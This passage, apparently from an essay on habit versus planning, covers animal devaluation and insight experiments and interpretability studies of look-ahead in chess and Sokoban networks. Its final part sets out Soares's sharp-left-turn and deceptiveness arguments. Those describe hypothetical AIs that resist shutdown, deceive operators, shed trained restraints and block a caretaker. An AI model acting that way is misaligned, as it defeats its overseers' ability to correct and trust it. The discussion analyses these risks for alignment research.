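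Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses for food with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed just as much whether or not they still wanted the food. This suggests that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

But practice doesn't always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive to the food's value despite long training if they had been choosing between actions that earned different foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol after at least 100 training sessions if they had just had some.

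Klossek and colleagues found the opposite in children after only about six minutes of training. They taught 42 children aged three and four to touch a red or green butterfly on a screen. Touching each butterfly played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the other half saw one at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then played three clips from one cartoon five times each to make the children tire of it, and stopped the butterflies from playing clips without telling them. Children who had been able to choose during training now preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, although they had hardly had time to form a habit in the everyday sense.

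An animal may also keep working for a food because it hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes that food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a drink of sugar water. They made some of the rats ill immediately after their only session with sugar water, and others six hours later, which was too late to make them dislike it. In a test the next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. This result doesn't show that the first action was a habit and the second was not.

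Another experiment counts against that conclusion. Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill, then let half of them taste sugar water again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than the other rats did, so that action did depend on the drink's value once they had learned it by tasting. The second action did not change. Balleine and colleagues suggest that actions close to the reward depend on Pavlovian learning, in which signals of food or drink trigger eagerness whatever the animal knows about its actions. On their account, a rat can fail the test without having a habit, and a drop in pressing isn't always evidence that the rat predicted anything.

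A rat that passes the test for the right reason may still not be looking ahead step by step. The fruit picker with stored totals would also pass, because changing the weight for apples immediately changes its scores.

### Pigeons, a box and a banana

Devaluation tests an action the animal has already practised, whereas a test of recombination needs a problem that requires the animal to combine skills in a new way. In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported giving chimpanzees such a problem. He hung a banana out of reach and left a crate a few metres away. After failing to reach the banana by jumping, one chimpanzee paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate and sprang from it to the banana. Köhler took the suddenness as a sign of insight, but little was known about what his chimpanzees had already done with boxes.

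Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, repeated the problem with pigeons, which don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things. They taught each bird to push a cardboard box towards a green spot that appeared at random places along the wall, and stopped rewarding pushes made when there was no spot. Separately, they taught the bird to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana overhead. They also left the bird alone with the banana until it gave up flying and jumping at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was there. For the test, they hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the spot.

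The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then they suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course as they went. They stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Comparisons with birds trained differently showed which experiences mattered.

| Birds | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four, including the first three | Pushing to the spot, climbing and pecking, giving up on flying and jumping | All solved it, one only after the experimenters dimmed bright filming lights |
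| One | The same, but without giving up on flying and jumping | Flew and jumped at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about seven |
| Two | Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | Never pushed the box |
| Two | Climbing and pecking, and pushing in no particular direction | Pushed aimlessly, though one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| Two | Pecking, but no climbing, tested with the box already under the banana | Stretched for the banana and gave up |

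The successful birds met Köhler's criteria for insight, since their solutions were sudden, direct and continuous. But Epstein and colleagues explain the solutions as chains of habits, which is also how the cue-driven robot gets to the lamp. In their account, the banana and the box at first prompted competing behaviour, which looked like puzzlement. The birds soon stopped reaching for the banana because reaching had failed before, and the box then prompted them to push it. They stopped pushing when the box was under the banana because that was their cue to climb.

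This account doesn't fully explain why the birds pushed towards the banana and not just anywhere. Epstein and colleagues found that birds trained to push towards the spot didn't push towards the banana until they had also learned to peck it. The banana may have become a target because it now mattered to the birds, much as the spot did, but Epstein and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The chains can also be longer. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, reports that a pigeon separately trained to open a door got a box from behind the door and used it to reach the banana.

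Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the original result with two birds. One failed at first, pushing the box around for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, without climbing on it. Cook and Fowler realised they had rewarded it the moment the box reached the target, so it may have learned to keep pushing until food came. They stopped rewarding pushes when the target was absent and added a two-second delay before the reward. The bird then solved the problem in 128 seconds.

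They also gave pigeons a choice between two boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal points on top, so a bird couldn't stand on it. The birds had learned to push both. A bird that understood it needed a box to stand on to reach the banana should have moved only the flat one. One pigeon, which had earlier solved the problem with a single box, pushed both boxes and failed to reach the banana in either of its two tests. Another eventually pecked the banana in all three of its tests, but in one of them it pushed the pointed box 302 centimetres and the flat one 183. It later learned within a single session to push one box and leave the other, so it could tell them apart.

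Cook and Fowler conclude that the pigeons didn't understand the box as a means to an end. The choice of box is weak evidence for this, because the birds had practised standing only on other boxes. A planner that had never learned what happens when a pigeon stands on a funnel might also pick the wrong one. The paths of the boxes are better evidence, because a planner that thought either box would do should have pushed one straight to the banana. When the second pigeon had only the flat box, it solved the problem in 24 seconds, and 92 percent of its pushes brought the box closer. With two boxes, the figure for the flat box was 53 to 75 percent. The second box also prompted pushing, which seems to have disrupted the chain of actions. That favours chained habits, although only a few birds took part.

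### A game with two choices

Researchers have studied people mostly with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In each round, a player presses one of two buttons and is taken to one of two screens, where she picks one of two pictures and may win money. Suppose the left button leads to the green screen 70 percent of the time and to the yellow screen 30 percent of the time, and the right button does the reverse. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that each picture's chance of winning drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so players have to keep learning.

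Now suppose the player presses left, gets the yellow screen, which is rare, and wins. A model-free learner, which only keeps track of how well each button has paid, becomes more likely to press left again. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of where the buttons lead. If it thinks the best yellow picture wins 70 percent of the time and the best green one 40 percent, it can work out

left: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.49

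right: 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.61

so it should press right. The two learners differ only after a rare screen.

| After pressing left | Model-free learner leans towards | Model-based learner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Green screen, win | Left | Left |
| Green screen, no win | Right | Right |
| Yellow screen, win | Left | Right |
| Yellow screen, no win | Right | Left |

Daw and colleagues found a mixture of the two patterns in people, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. Many later studies used the proportions of this mixture to measure how much someone plans.

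Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a strategy of this kind. A player learns to press right when the yellow screen has recently led to rewards, and left when the green one has. She uses the recent rewards as a cue, so she doesn't need to predict where the buttons lead, but her choices still match every answer in the model-based column of the table.

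One remedy is to reverse the buttons from time to time, so that left now usually leads to yellow. A player who follows the old rules then usually reaches the wrong screen, while a planner who has noticed the reversal adjusts at once. This rules out the simple version of the strategy but, like each improvement to the task, leaves open versions that use more cues. With long practice, a player could in principle learn four rules, one for each combination of which screen has been giving rewards and how the buttons currently work.

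People can also look model-free when they are planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work suggesting that some of them plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works. For instance, a player who believes that winning makes a button lucky may press it again because she expects another win.

Players also have little reason to plan. In the example above, even someone who knew all the odds would win only about 12 more prizes per 100 rounds by always pressing right than by always pressing left. In simulations reported in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning didn't make choices on the original task more accurate. Akam and colleagues explain that the task needs chance to separate the strategies, but chance also reduces the benefit of working out the best choice. A person who doesn't plan in this game may therefore still be able to plan.

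### Mixtures of habit and planning

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed in 2012 that habits are sequences of actions, and that a planner chooses each sequence as a whole. In the two-step task, a player might choose "left button, then upper picture" because she expects a reward, and then carry out both steps without considering which screen has come up. Her second choice would look like a habit, although she planned the sequence it belongs to. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* discusses this alternative explanation for behavior in the task. If this proposal is right, some of what researchers count as model-free learning comes from planning with whole sequences of actions.

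Habit can also take over where planning stops. In 2016, Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which a person looks ahead a few steps and then relies on a stored value for the rest. Suppose a driver is choosing between two streets. One takes 3 minutes to reach a junction from which the rest of the trip usually takes 10, and the other takes 5 minutes to reach a junction from which it usually takes 6. The totals are 13 and 11 minutes, so she takes the second street. Her planning can account for roadworks on that street, but not beyond the junction, where she relies on remembered times.

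This scheme is much like the robot that imagines *k* skills and then looks up a score. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that it reproduces several findings, including that time pressure makes people plan less deeply and that behaviour gradually shifts towards habit during training. On this view, the useful measurement is how far ahead a person looks before falling back on habit, which may vary from day to day in the same person.

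People may also store predictions, as the fruit picker does. To test this, an experimenter can change either the rewards or the routes. Suppose a player learns that a red door leads through one corridor to a room with ten coins, and a blue door through another corridor to a room with one coin. The experimenter then starts her in the corridors, without passing through the doors, and lets her discover either that the coins have switched rooms or that each corridor now leads to the other room, both of which make the blue door the better choice.

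| Strategy | After the coins change places | After the corridors change places |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Red door | Red door |
| Stored predictions | Blue door | Red door |
| Planning | Blue door | Blue door |

A player who relies on stored predictions still expects the red door to lead to the first room. This helps her choose correctly after the coins move, but misleads her if the corridors have changed. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran experiments of this general kind and found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. This result suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions, and it is hard to explain by simple habit or full planning alone.

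Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a continuum from planning one step at a time to planning with stored predictions. At one end, a person simulates each step, and at the other, she looks up all the expected future visits at once. In between, she might simulate the trip to the airport as one step and the flight as another.

### What choices can settle

An experimenter can use choices to rule out a specific mechanism. If a rat stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, without having tasted the food there, it isn't following a habit that ignores the food's value. If a player picks the right door the first time after the corridors change, she isn't relying on predictions she stored before the change. Varied and unfamiliar changes make this evidence stronger because the player can't have practised a response to each one, though she could still be using a rule that carries over from earlier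 experience.

Choices also don't show when a person compared her options. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate possible futures while choosing, when receiving a reward, and while resting between rounds. A player might go over the building in her head during a break and update her stored predictions. She would then pass the hardest test in the table by picking the blue door without simulating anything further.

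Response times and the effects of time pressure and distraction give some evidence about when people do the computation behind a choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of millions of online chess games in which players thought longer in positions where planning was more useful, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. In other experiments, having to move quickly or count backwards affected chess experts more than novices. This fits the view that experts search more deeply, since these demands should disrupt pattern recognition less than search. But some studies have found no difference in search between experts and novices, and Kuperwajs and colleagues say there is still no theory of the steps by which people plan in chess.

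Brain recordings come closer to testing for the difference between the two lamp robots. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the activity of these cells sweeps forward along the paths it could take, as if it were already moving along them. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the sweeps correspond closely to where the rat goes next. The cue-driven robot has no representation of places ahead. To show that the rat is searching, though, experimenters would also have to change or block the sweeps and find that the rat then chooses differently.

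## What has been found inside trained neural networks

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than rats because researchers can read every number a network computes, change one in the middle of a decision, and rerun the decision to see whether the output changes. Before anyone did this with networks that might be searching, people argued about what training was likely to produce.

### What training favours

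Hubinger and colleagues argued that when a task needs a very complicated policy, training should often produce a program that searches for good actions at run time. Training tends to favour simple policies, and such a program can be far shorter than a list of good actions for every situation.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objected that short programs can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, is a short program that sorts a pack of cards by shuffling it until the cards happen to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards. Programmers often like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network's internal values to do well within limits on steps and memory that its designers have fixed. If the network can run only 50 steps in a row, using some of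 them to compare options leaves fewer for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore thought training was more likely to produce a bundle of heuristics than a search.

He allowed for exceptions, such as a network trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, which may well learn to search because these mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The argument also doesn't cover systems that steer towards a goal without comparing options, such as a guided missile.

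Wentworth answered that search can take much less computation than this suggests, because a network can reuse problem relaxation across many tasks and reuse the search itself on subgoals. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world often face circumstances they have never met, so they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. For example, a delivery robot gains little from memorizing floor plans if its trainers put it in a new building every day.

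Vendrov wrote that the post had moved him "substantially" towards expecting networks to learn something like A*, despite the extra computation. But he thought the point about subgoals applied only to networks that run the same part repeatedly, which ordinary transformers don't do, and he still rejected the claim that training favours short programs.

That claim depends on what kind of simplicity training rewards. Training often includes weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small but doesn't necessarily make them easy to describe. The size of the weights is usually measured by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A thousand unrelated weights of around 0.01 have a norm of only about 0.3, but describing them takes a long list. Two weights of 100 have a norm of about 141 but a very short description.

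Another argument for short programs is based on counting. Suppose a network has 100 dials with ten settings each. If a policy depends on the exact position of only 20 dials, the other 80 can be anywhere, so 10⁸⁰ combinations produce that policy. A policy that depends on 60 dials has only 10⁴⁰ combinations, so training is much less likely to find it. Vendrov doubted this argument because it seemed to imply that people could shrink a large language model to a tenth or a hundredth of its size without much loss, and he said that in practice they could only about halve it. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a policy would already be much easier to find if half the directions were free. He also had some mathematics suggesting that small norms and short descriptions go together, and Vendrov agreed that this would be crucial if it was right.

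The dispute didn't settle what to expect, and later in 2022 NicholasKees and janus wrote that people had very little idea which algorithms networks would learn. But the arguments suggest looking for search first on tasks where situations rarely repeat and shortcuts often fail. Hard chess puzzles and the game of Sokoban are both like this, so finding search in networks that solve them is only weak evidence that it is common elsewhere.

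### Looking ahead in a chess network

In the discussion of his post, Vendrov guessed that the policy network of the game-playing program AlphaZero didn't search, but he was unsure because its designers had trained it to imitate the results of a search. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a similar design, has a network that suggests moves and rates positions, and a conventional search program that uses the network to explore further.

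*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without its search program. The network processes the board once and gives each legal move a probability. Even playing this way, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

To find positions that are hard to solve by simple heuristics, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, dropped those a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept those of the rest that Leela got right, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though no piece will land there until the third move.

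Leela's network has 15 layers, and each layer computes a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. This let Jenner and colleagues test one square at a time with activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for instance by removing a piece, and ran Leela on both boards. Then they reran the original board, replacing one square's numbers in one layer with those from the altered board. If the swap made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the original numbers carried information that Leela was using.

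Replacing the layer 10 numbers for the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the right move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The altered square and the square where the first move lands also mattered, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

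Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the network's choice of move. The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads, which have a weight for every pair of squares. In one head, a single weight often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero reduced the odds of the right move by a factor of at least 4.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

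Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Leela has heads that mostly connect squares a knight could move between, and similar ones for bishops and rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's landing square. Such interventions reduced the odds of the right move by a factor of at least 4.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles in this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

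A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's numbers. One trained on Leela identified the landing square of the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a copy of Leela with random internal values.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. Interfering with information about a future move changes the present one, and this kind of test is missing for the rat in the maze. The evidence of search is weaker, because the puzzles have one clearly best line of play and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several. Leela might follow one promising line and switch to a safe move if that line turns out badly, which would be search in the strict sense, or it might never reject the line it follows.

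The network could also have learned several-move patterns, such as a knight sacrifice that goes with a rook checkmate, and recognize each one as a whole. The piece heads are some evidence against this, because they appear to compute the effects of a move from how the piece moves. But the results were weaker in puzzles where Black doesn't immediately capture on the square White has just moved to, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

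*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for near and distant moves. The paper also presents evidence that the network takes several possible lines into account. This brings Leela closer to search in the strict sense, although how it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

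Leela is a poor guide to other networks because it was trained to match the output of a search, which made it more likely than most networks to learn something similar to search.

### When heuristics override the look-ahead

A network can look ahead and still choose a move for other reasons. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the output of each of Leela's layers directly into the part that normally turns the last layer's output into moves. This gives a rough idea of what Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. In one puzzle, the top choice changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

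In other puzzles, Leela ranked the right move first in some earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar criteria. In a separate general set, 57 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

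The look-ahead seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move still has an unusually large effect, and so does the single weight that Jenner and colleagues found. Leela also has an output that estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles it rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. A program that compared the two positions would therefore nearly always have rejected Leela's choice.

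Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of the look-ahead, mostly at the very end of the network. They tested this by shifting the numbers in a late layer so that stopping the opponent's threats counted for less. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

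The result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The answers to chess puzzles are often sacrifices, so anything that makes Leela play more boldly might help it solve them. With the same change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles it had never got right at any layer, where there was no forgotten answer to recover.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training rewards the wrong moves by running the search that supplies its training targets on the forgotten puzzles. The search put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the right move, so training would have rewarded that move if the position had come up. The researchers suggest that a habit of safe play, sensible in ordinary games, carries over to positions where it is a mistake.

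The last layer greatly improves Leela's play in general. When Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670. Leela's selection rule therefore seems to combine look-ahead with heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes determine the move. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it always determined the move would make wrong predictions in thousands of these puzzles.

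### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that learned to play this game on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or simulator and, unlike Leela, no search to imitate.

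The network runs three rounds of computation before each move and carries information from one round to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues had already shown that agents of this type do better with extra time to compute. An agent that searches should benefit from extra time, but one that uses complicated heuristics might too, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the agent.

Researchers used probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the grid, and in which direction. They also used probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square again, and from which side. The probes were far more accurate when they read the agent's internal activations than when they read the board. Each probe had only 160 adjustable values, so the probes are unlikely to have worked out the routes themselves.

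When Bush and colleagues drew the results as arrows on the grid, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem. In some levels, a short route appeared first but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it.

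To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted it as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of about the same size.

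| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same test, random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same test, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns had erratic effects, but in every comparison the agent took the long route more often with the real patterns. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the agent's internal plan also changed to fit the new route.

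In another experiment, the agent had to stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Its internal plans became more accurate over those rounds. Tests at many points early in training showed that the agent began to solve more levels with the extra time at around the stage when the probes could read its plans reliably.

The agent also forms plans in levels unlike those it trained on. Bush and colleagues give examples with extra boxes and targets, and with walls that appear or disappear during play. The agent can't have memorized complete routes for these levels, so it must be combining smaller pieces that it learned.

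This is the strongest evidence here for search in the strict sense, since the agent forms plans, revises them when they would fail, and acts on them. The evidence for revision is the weakest part, because Bush and colleagues show it with individual examples, whereas they measured the effect of plans on behaviour across hundreds of levels. A route might also change because a rule extends or deletes arrows based on what is on neighbouring squares, without any comparison of whole routes. But the agent could be searching by applying many such rules repeatedly.

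The agent's search is far from general-purpose, because its goal is always to get boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Collections of heuristics

Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues showing that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than one general method. In a language model, for instance, one component might respond to any subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180.

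A few such rules can pick out an exact answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. One rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third, triggered by the last digits of the two numbers, favours answers that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three, although none of the rules subtracts 68 from 226. The same rules can combine with others to solve sums the model has never seen, so this is recombination without search. But arithmetic doesn't need search, because the methods people learn at school lead straight to the answer, so the finding is better evidence against models using general procedures than against their using search.

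The heuristics hypothesis treats a network as a large collection of simple functions, such as looking up a fact or checking whether two features occur together. On this view, later layers use the results of earlier ones, and the network handles new situations by combining its heuristics in new ways. If so, networks may be able to become much more capable mainly by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them.

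The hypothesis allows a network to search and plan, provided it does so using simple functions. Leela's piece heads might be an example. A head that connects squares a knight could move between is simple, but several heads together may compute what happens after a sacrifice.

This flexibility is also the hypothesis's main weakness. Any computation can be broken down into enough simple functions, so the general claim is nearly impossible to refute. Researchers could test a more specific version, which predicts that people could explain a single run of a network with a manageable number of understandable heuristics, perhaps between a thousand and a million. Even so, researchers should expect to miss more of the complicated procedures than of the heuristics, because a simple rule in one place is much easier to spot than a computation spread across the whole network.

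### Language models and written reasoning

Chess is convenient for this research because people know how to write chess programs that look ahead, so they know what to look for in a trained network. Nobody knows as precisely what a program for writing letters or diagnosing illnesses should contain.

Language models contain some information about later words in a text. Jenner and colleagues describe 2023 work in which Pal and colleagues partly predicted later words from the numbers a model had computed at an earlier point in the text. But Pal and colleagues didn't focus on whether those numbers affect the next word the model writes. The model might be planning the later words, or the numbers might only reflect what the text so far makes likely. Brinkmann and colleagues went further by working out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for finding paths through branching diagrams.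 However, they had trained that transformer for research, on one narrow task.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can search in their text as well as in their layers. Suppose someone asks for a train that will get her to a meeting by nine. The model might write down the 7:40, work out that it arrives at 9:15, and try the 7:10 instead. If it drops the first train because of the predicted arrival time, this is search in the strict sense. Such a model can do this for many kinds of problem, so it is much closer to general-purpose search than Leela or the Sokoban agent.

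Bush and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason in this way, corrects itself partway through its reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, after which reinforcement learning trains the successful chains back into the model. With enough training on timetables, the model might write down the 7:10 first, without considering the 7:40. That would be precomputation, much like the rules Soar stores after a search.

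The reason a model writes for rejecting an option may not be the real reason for its choice. The model might have favoured the 7:10 from the start because most timetable questions in its training had early trains as answers. Language models can also override correct answers, much as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could read the right answer from a model's middle layers, but the model gave a wrong one because its prompt contained false examples or it had learned to agree with the user.

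Researchers can test for this by changing the text, as they change the numbers inside Leela. In the train example, they could edit the model's working so that the 7:40 arrives at 8:45, then let the model continue. If it still switches to the 7:10, the arrival time probably wasn't what made it reject the 7:40.

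## Whether the sharp-left-turn argument needs the distinction

Leela and the Sokoban agent are each good at one game, whereas Nate Soares's argument for a sharp left turn is about an AI that becomes good at nearly everything. In a 2022 essay, Soares predicts that some team will eventually have an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well beyond anything its training covered. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time. He doesn't say whether this AI would compare plans at run time or only combine its skills in new ways, so we have to check what each step of his argument requires.

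### The argument

Soares compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to pass on genes. Once people could reason abstractly, they could have started to eat and have sex purely to spread their genes, but they invented condoms and kept eating for pleasure.

He then imagines a company that trains AIs in many games and simulations. The trainers teach them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to leave some of a game world's resources alone, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything goes well until one AI's abilities start to reach far beyond its training. It then tries to avoid being shut down, and deceives people when that helps. Soares's explanation can be set out in five steps:

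1. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
2. These lessons share a simple logical structure, and training that goes far enough tends to fall into it.
3. The structure works for almost any goal, so it leaves open what the AI is trying to achieve.
4. Nothing comparable pulls the AI's goal towards the one its trainers intended.
5. Staying switched on and unhindered helps with almost any goal, so the restraints that trainers added give way.

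Soares compares the simple structure to arithmetic. People can pool and share apples in endless ways, but a few laws cover every case. A child who learns the laws doesn't have to memorize each sum and stops making her old mistakes. Soares thinks a capable AI will lose its trained restraints much as the child loses her mistakes, because the restraints conflict with the conclusions of its general reasoning.

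### Which steps need search

An agent that never searches can learn the same lessons from different tasks. A robot that has worked in many office buildings may learn to get the key before going to a locked door, and that rule will also help it in a bank.

The claim that training falls into a simple structure comes closest to requiring a distinct search engine. If that structure is a general planner, a network that acquires it can plan in any field it knows enough about, so its abilities might jump in many fields at once. If the network instead has a large collection of heuristics, getting better at chemistry will help it with psychology only as far as the two share heuristics. Its abilities could still grow quickly, but training would have no single structure to fall into. Vendrov's argument that training favours better heuristics over search therefore counts against this claim. However,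 in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he allows that training might select for control, including layered control, and a general method of control could also be simple.

The claim that the structure leaves the goal open fits a general-purpose search well, because such a search takes its goal as an input. The cue-driven robot has no such input, so its trainers would have to change its cues to make it leave the lamp off and water a plant. But Soares's argument can rest on the weaker claim that being skilled doesn't determine what the skills are used for, since a locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at picking locks.

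The claim that nothing in training pulls an agent's goal towards the intended one applies to both kinds of agent. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a version of it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that alignment is very hard. Training can correct an AI's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with a wrong goal may make no mistakes during training. Suppose one delivery robot is trying to get parcels to people and another is trying to get signatures on its screen. As long as the right people always sign, both get full marks.

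Restraints fail only if the AI's selection rule depends on results. A cue-driven robot that has learned to stop when the caretaker raises a hand will still stop after it gets better at pushing crates. An AI that chooses whatever gets results will sometimes get better ones by breaking a restraint. It could do this without comparing plans at run time, because a learned rule might lead it to the same action. So this step still stands even though the four-premise argument failed to show that capable agents search in the strict sense. But a learned rule works only in situations it generalizes to, so an AI that works out new plans could break restraints in more situations that nobody thought to test.

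Soares says he isn't predicting that the AI will rewrite itself, since people are far more capable than other animals even though they can't redesign their brains. He also says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Proof that very capable networks are only collections of narrow heuristics would be a good candidate for such an understanding, since it would undermine the idea that they converge on a single structure.

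### Harmful plans from harmless parts

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) makes a related argument that starts from recombination. Some researchers hope to make an AI honest by training it to avoid deceptive outputs, and perhaps also the thoughts that lead to them. Soares objects that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts. Deceiving the operators would sometimes help the AI with its task. This is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts may exploit it without having any single thought that looks deceptive. It could do so with innocent thought patterns, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or solving a simpler version and carrying the answer back.

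The lamp robot could do a different kind of harm. Suppose its trainers have taught it to drop any thought about hindering the caretaker. It also habitually checks its records for anything that went along with success, and recreates the conditions of its best runs. It notices that the lamp came on more often when a spare crate stood by the back door, so it pushes a crate there and blocks the caretaker's way without having thought about the caretaker.

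Trainers can't easily get rid of an AI's habit of combining useful patterns in new ways. Soares thinks that preventing this would severely limit what the AI can do, while learning to avoid openly deceptive thoughts would limit it little. He also expects honesty training to look successful at first, because an AI with few general patterns has few ways to get around the training.

He sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI that really wouldn't do its tasks better by deceiving its developers, so that it could consider deception as carefully as it liked and decide against it. Or they could make sure its thought patterns never combine in a way that exploits deception. He thinks this would take much more insight into the AI's thinking than people expect when they propose simply penalizing deception.

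This is a good reply to anyone who trusts a recombining AI because each of its skills is safe. But it doesn't show that recombination is dangerous without search, since one of the harmless patterns in Soares's illustration is a search for solutions to an abstract problem. The lamp robot managed without search only because a crate happened to have stood by the back door before. Otherwise, it would have had to predict what a crate there would do. Mark Xu of the research group ARC asked why an AI would get around its training in such an elaborate way instead of a more mundane one, and Soares agreed the question was fair.

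### Deep and shallow patterns

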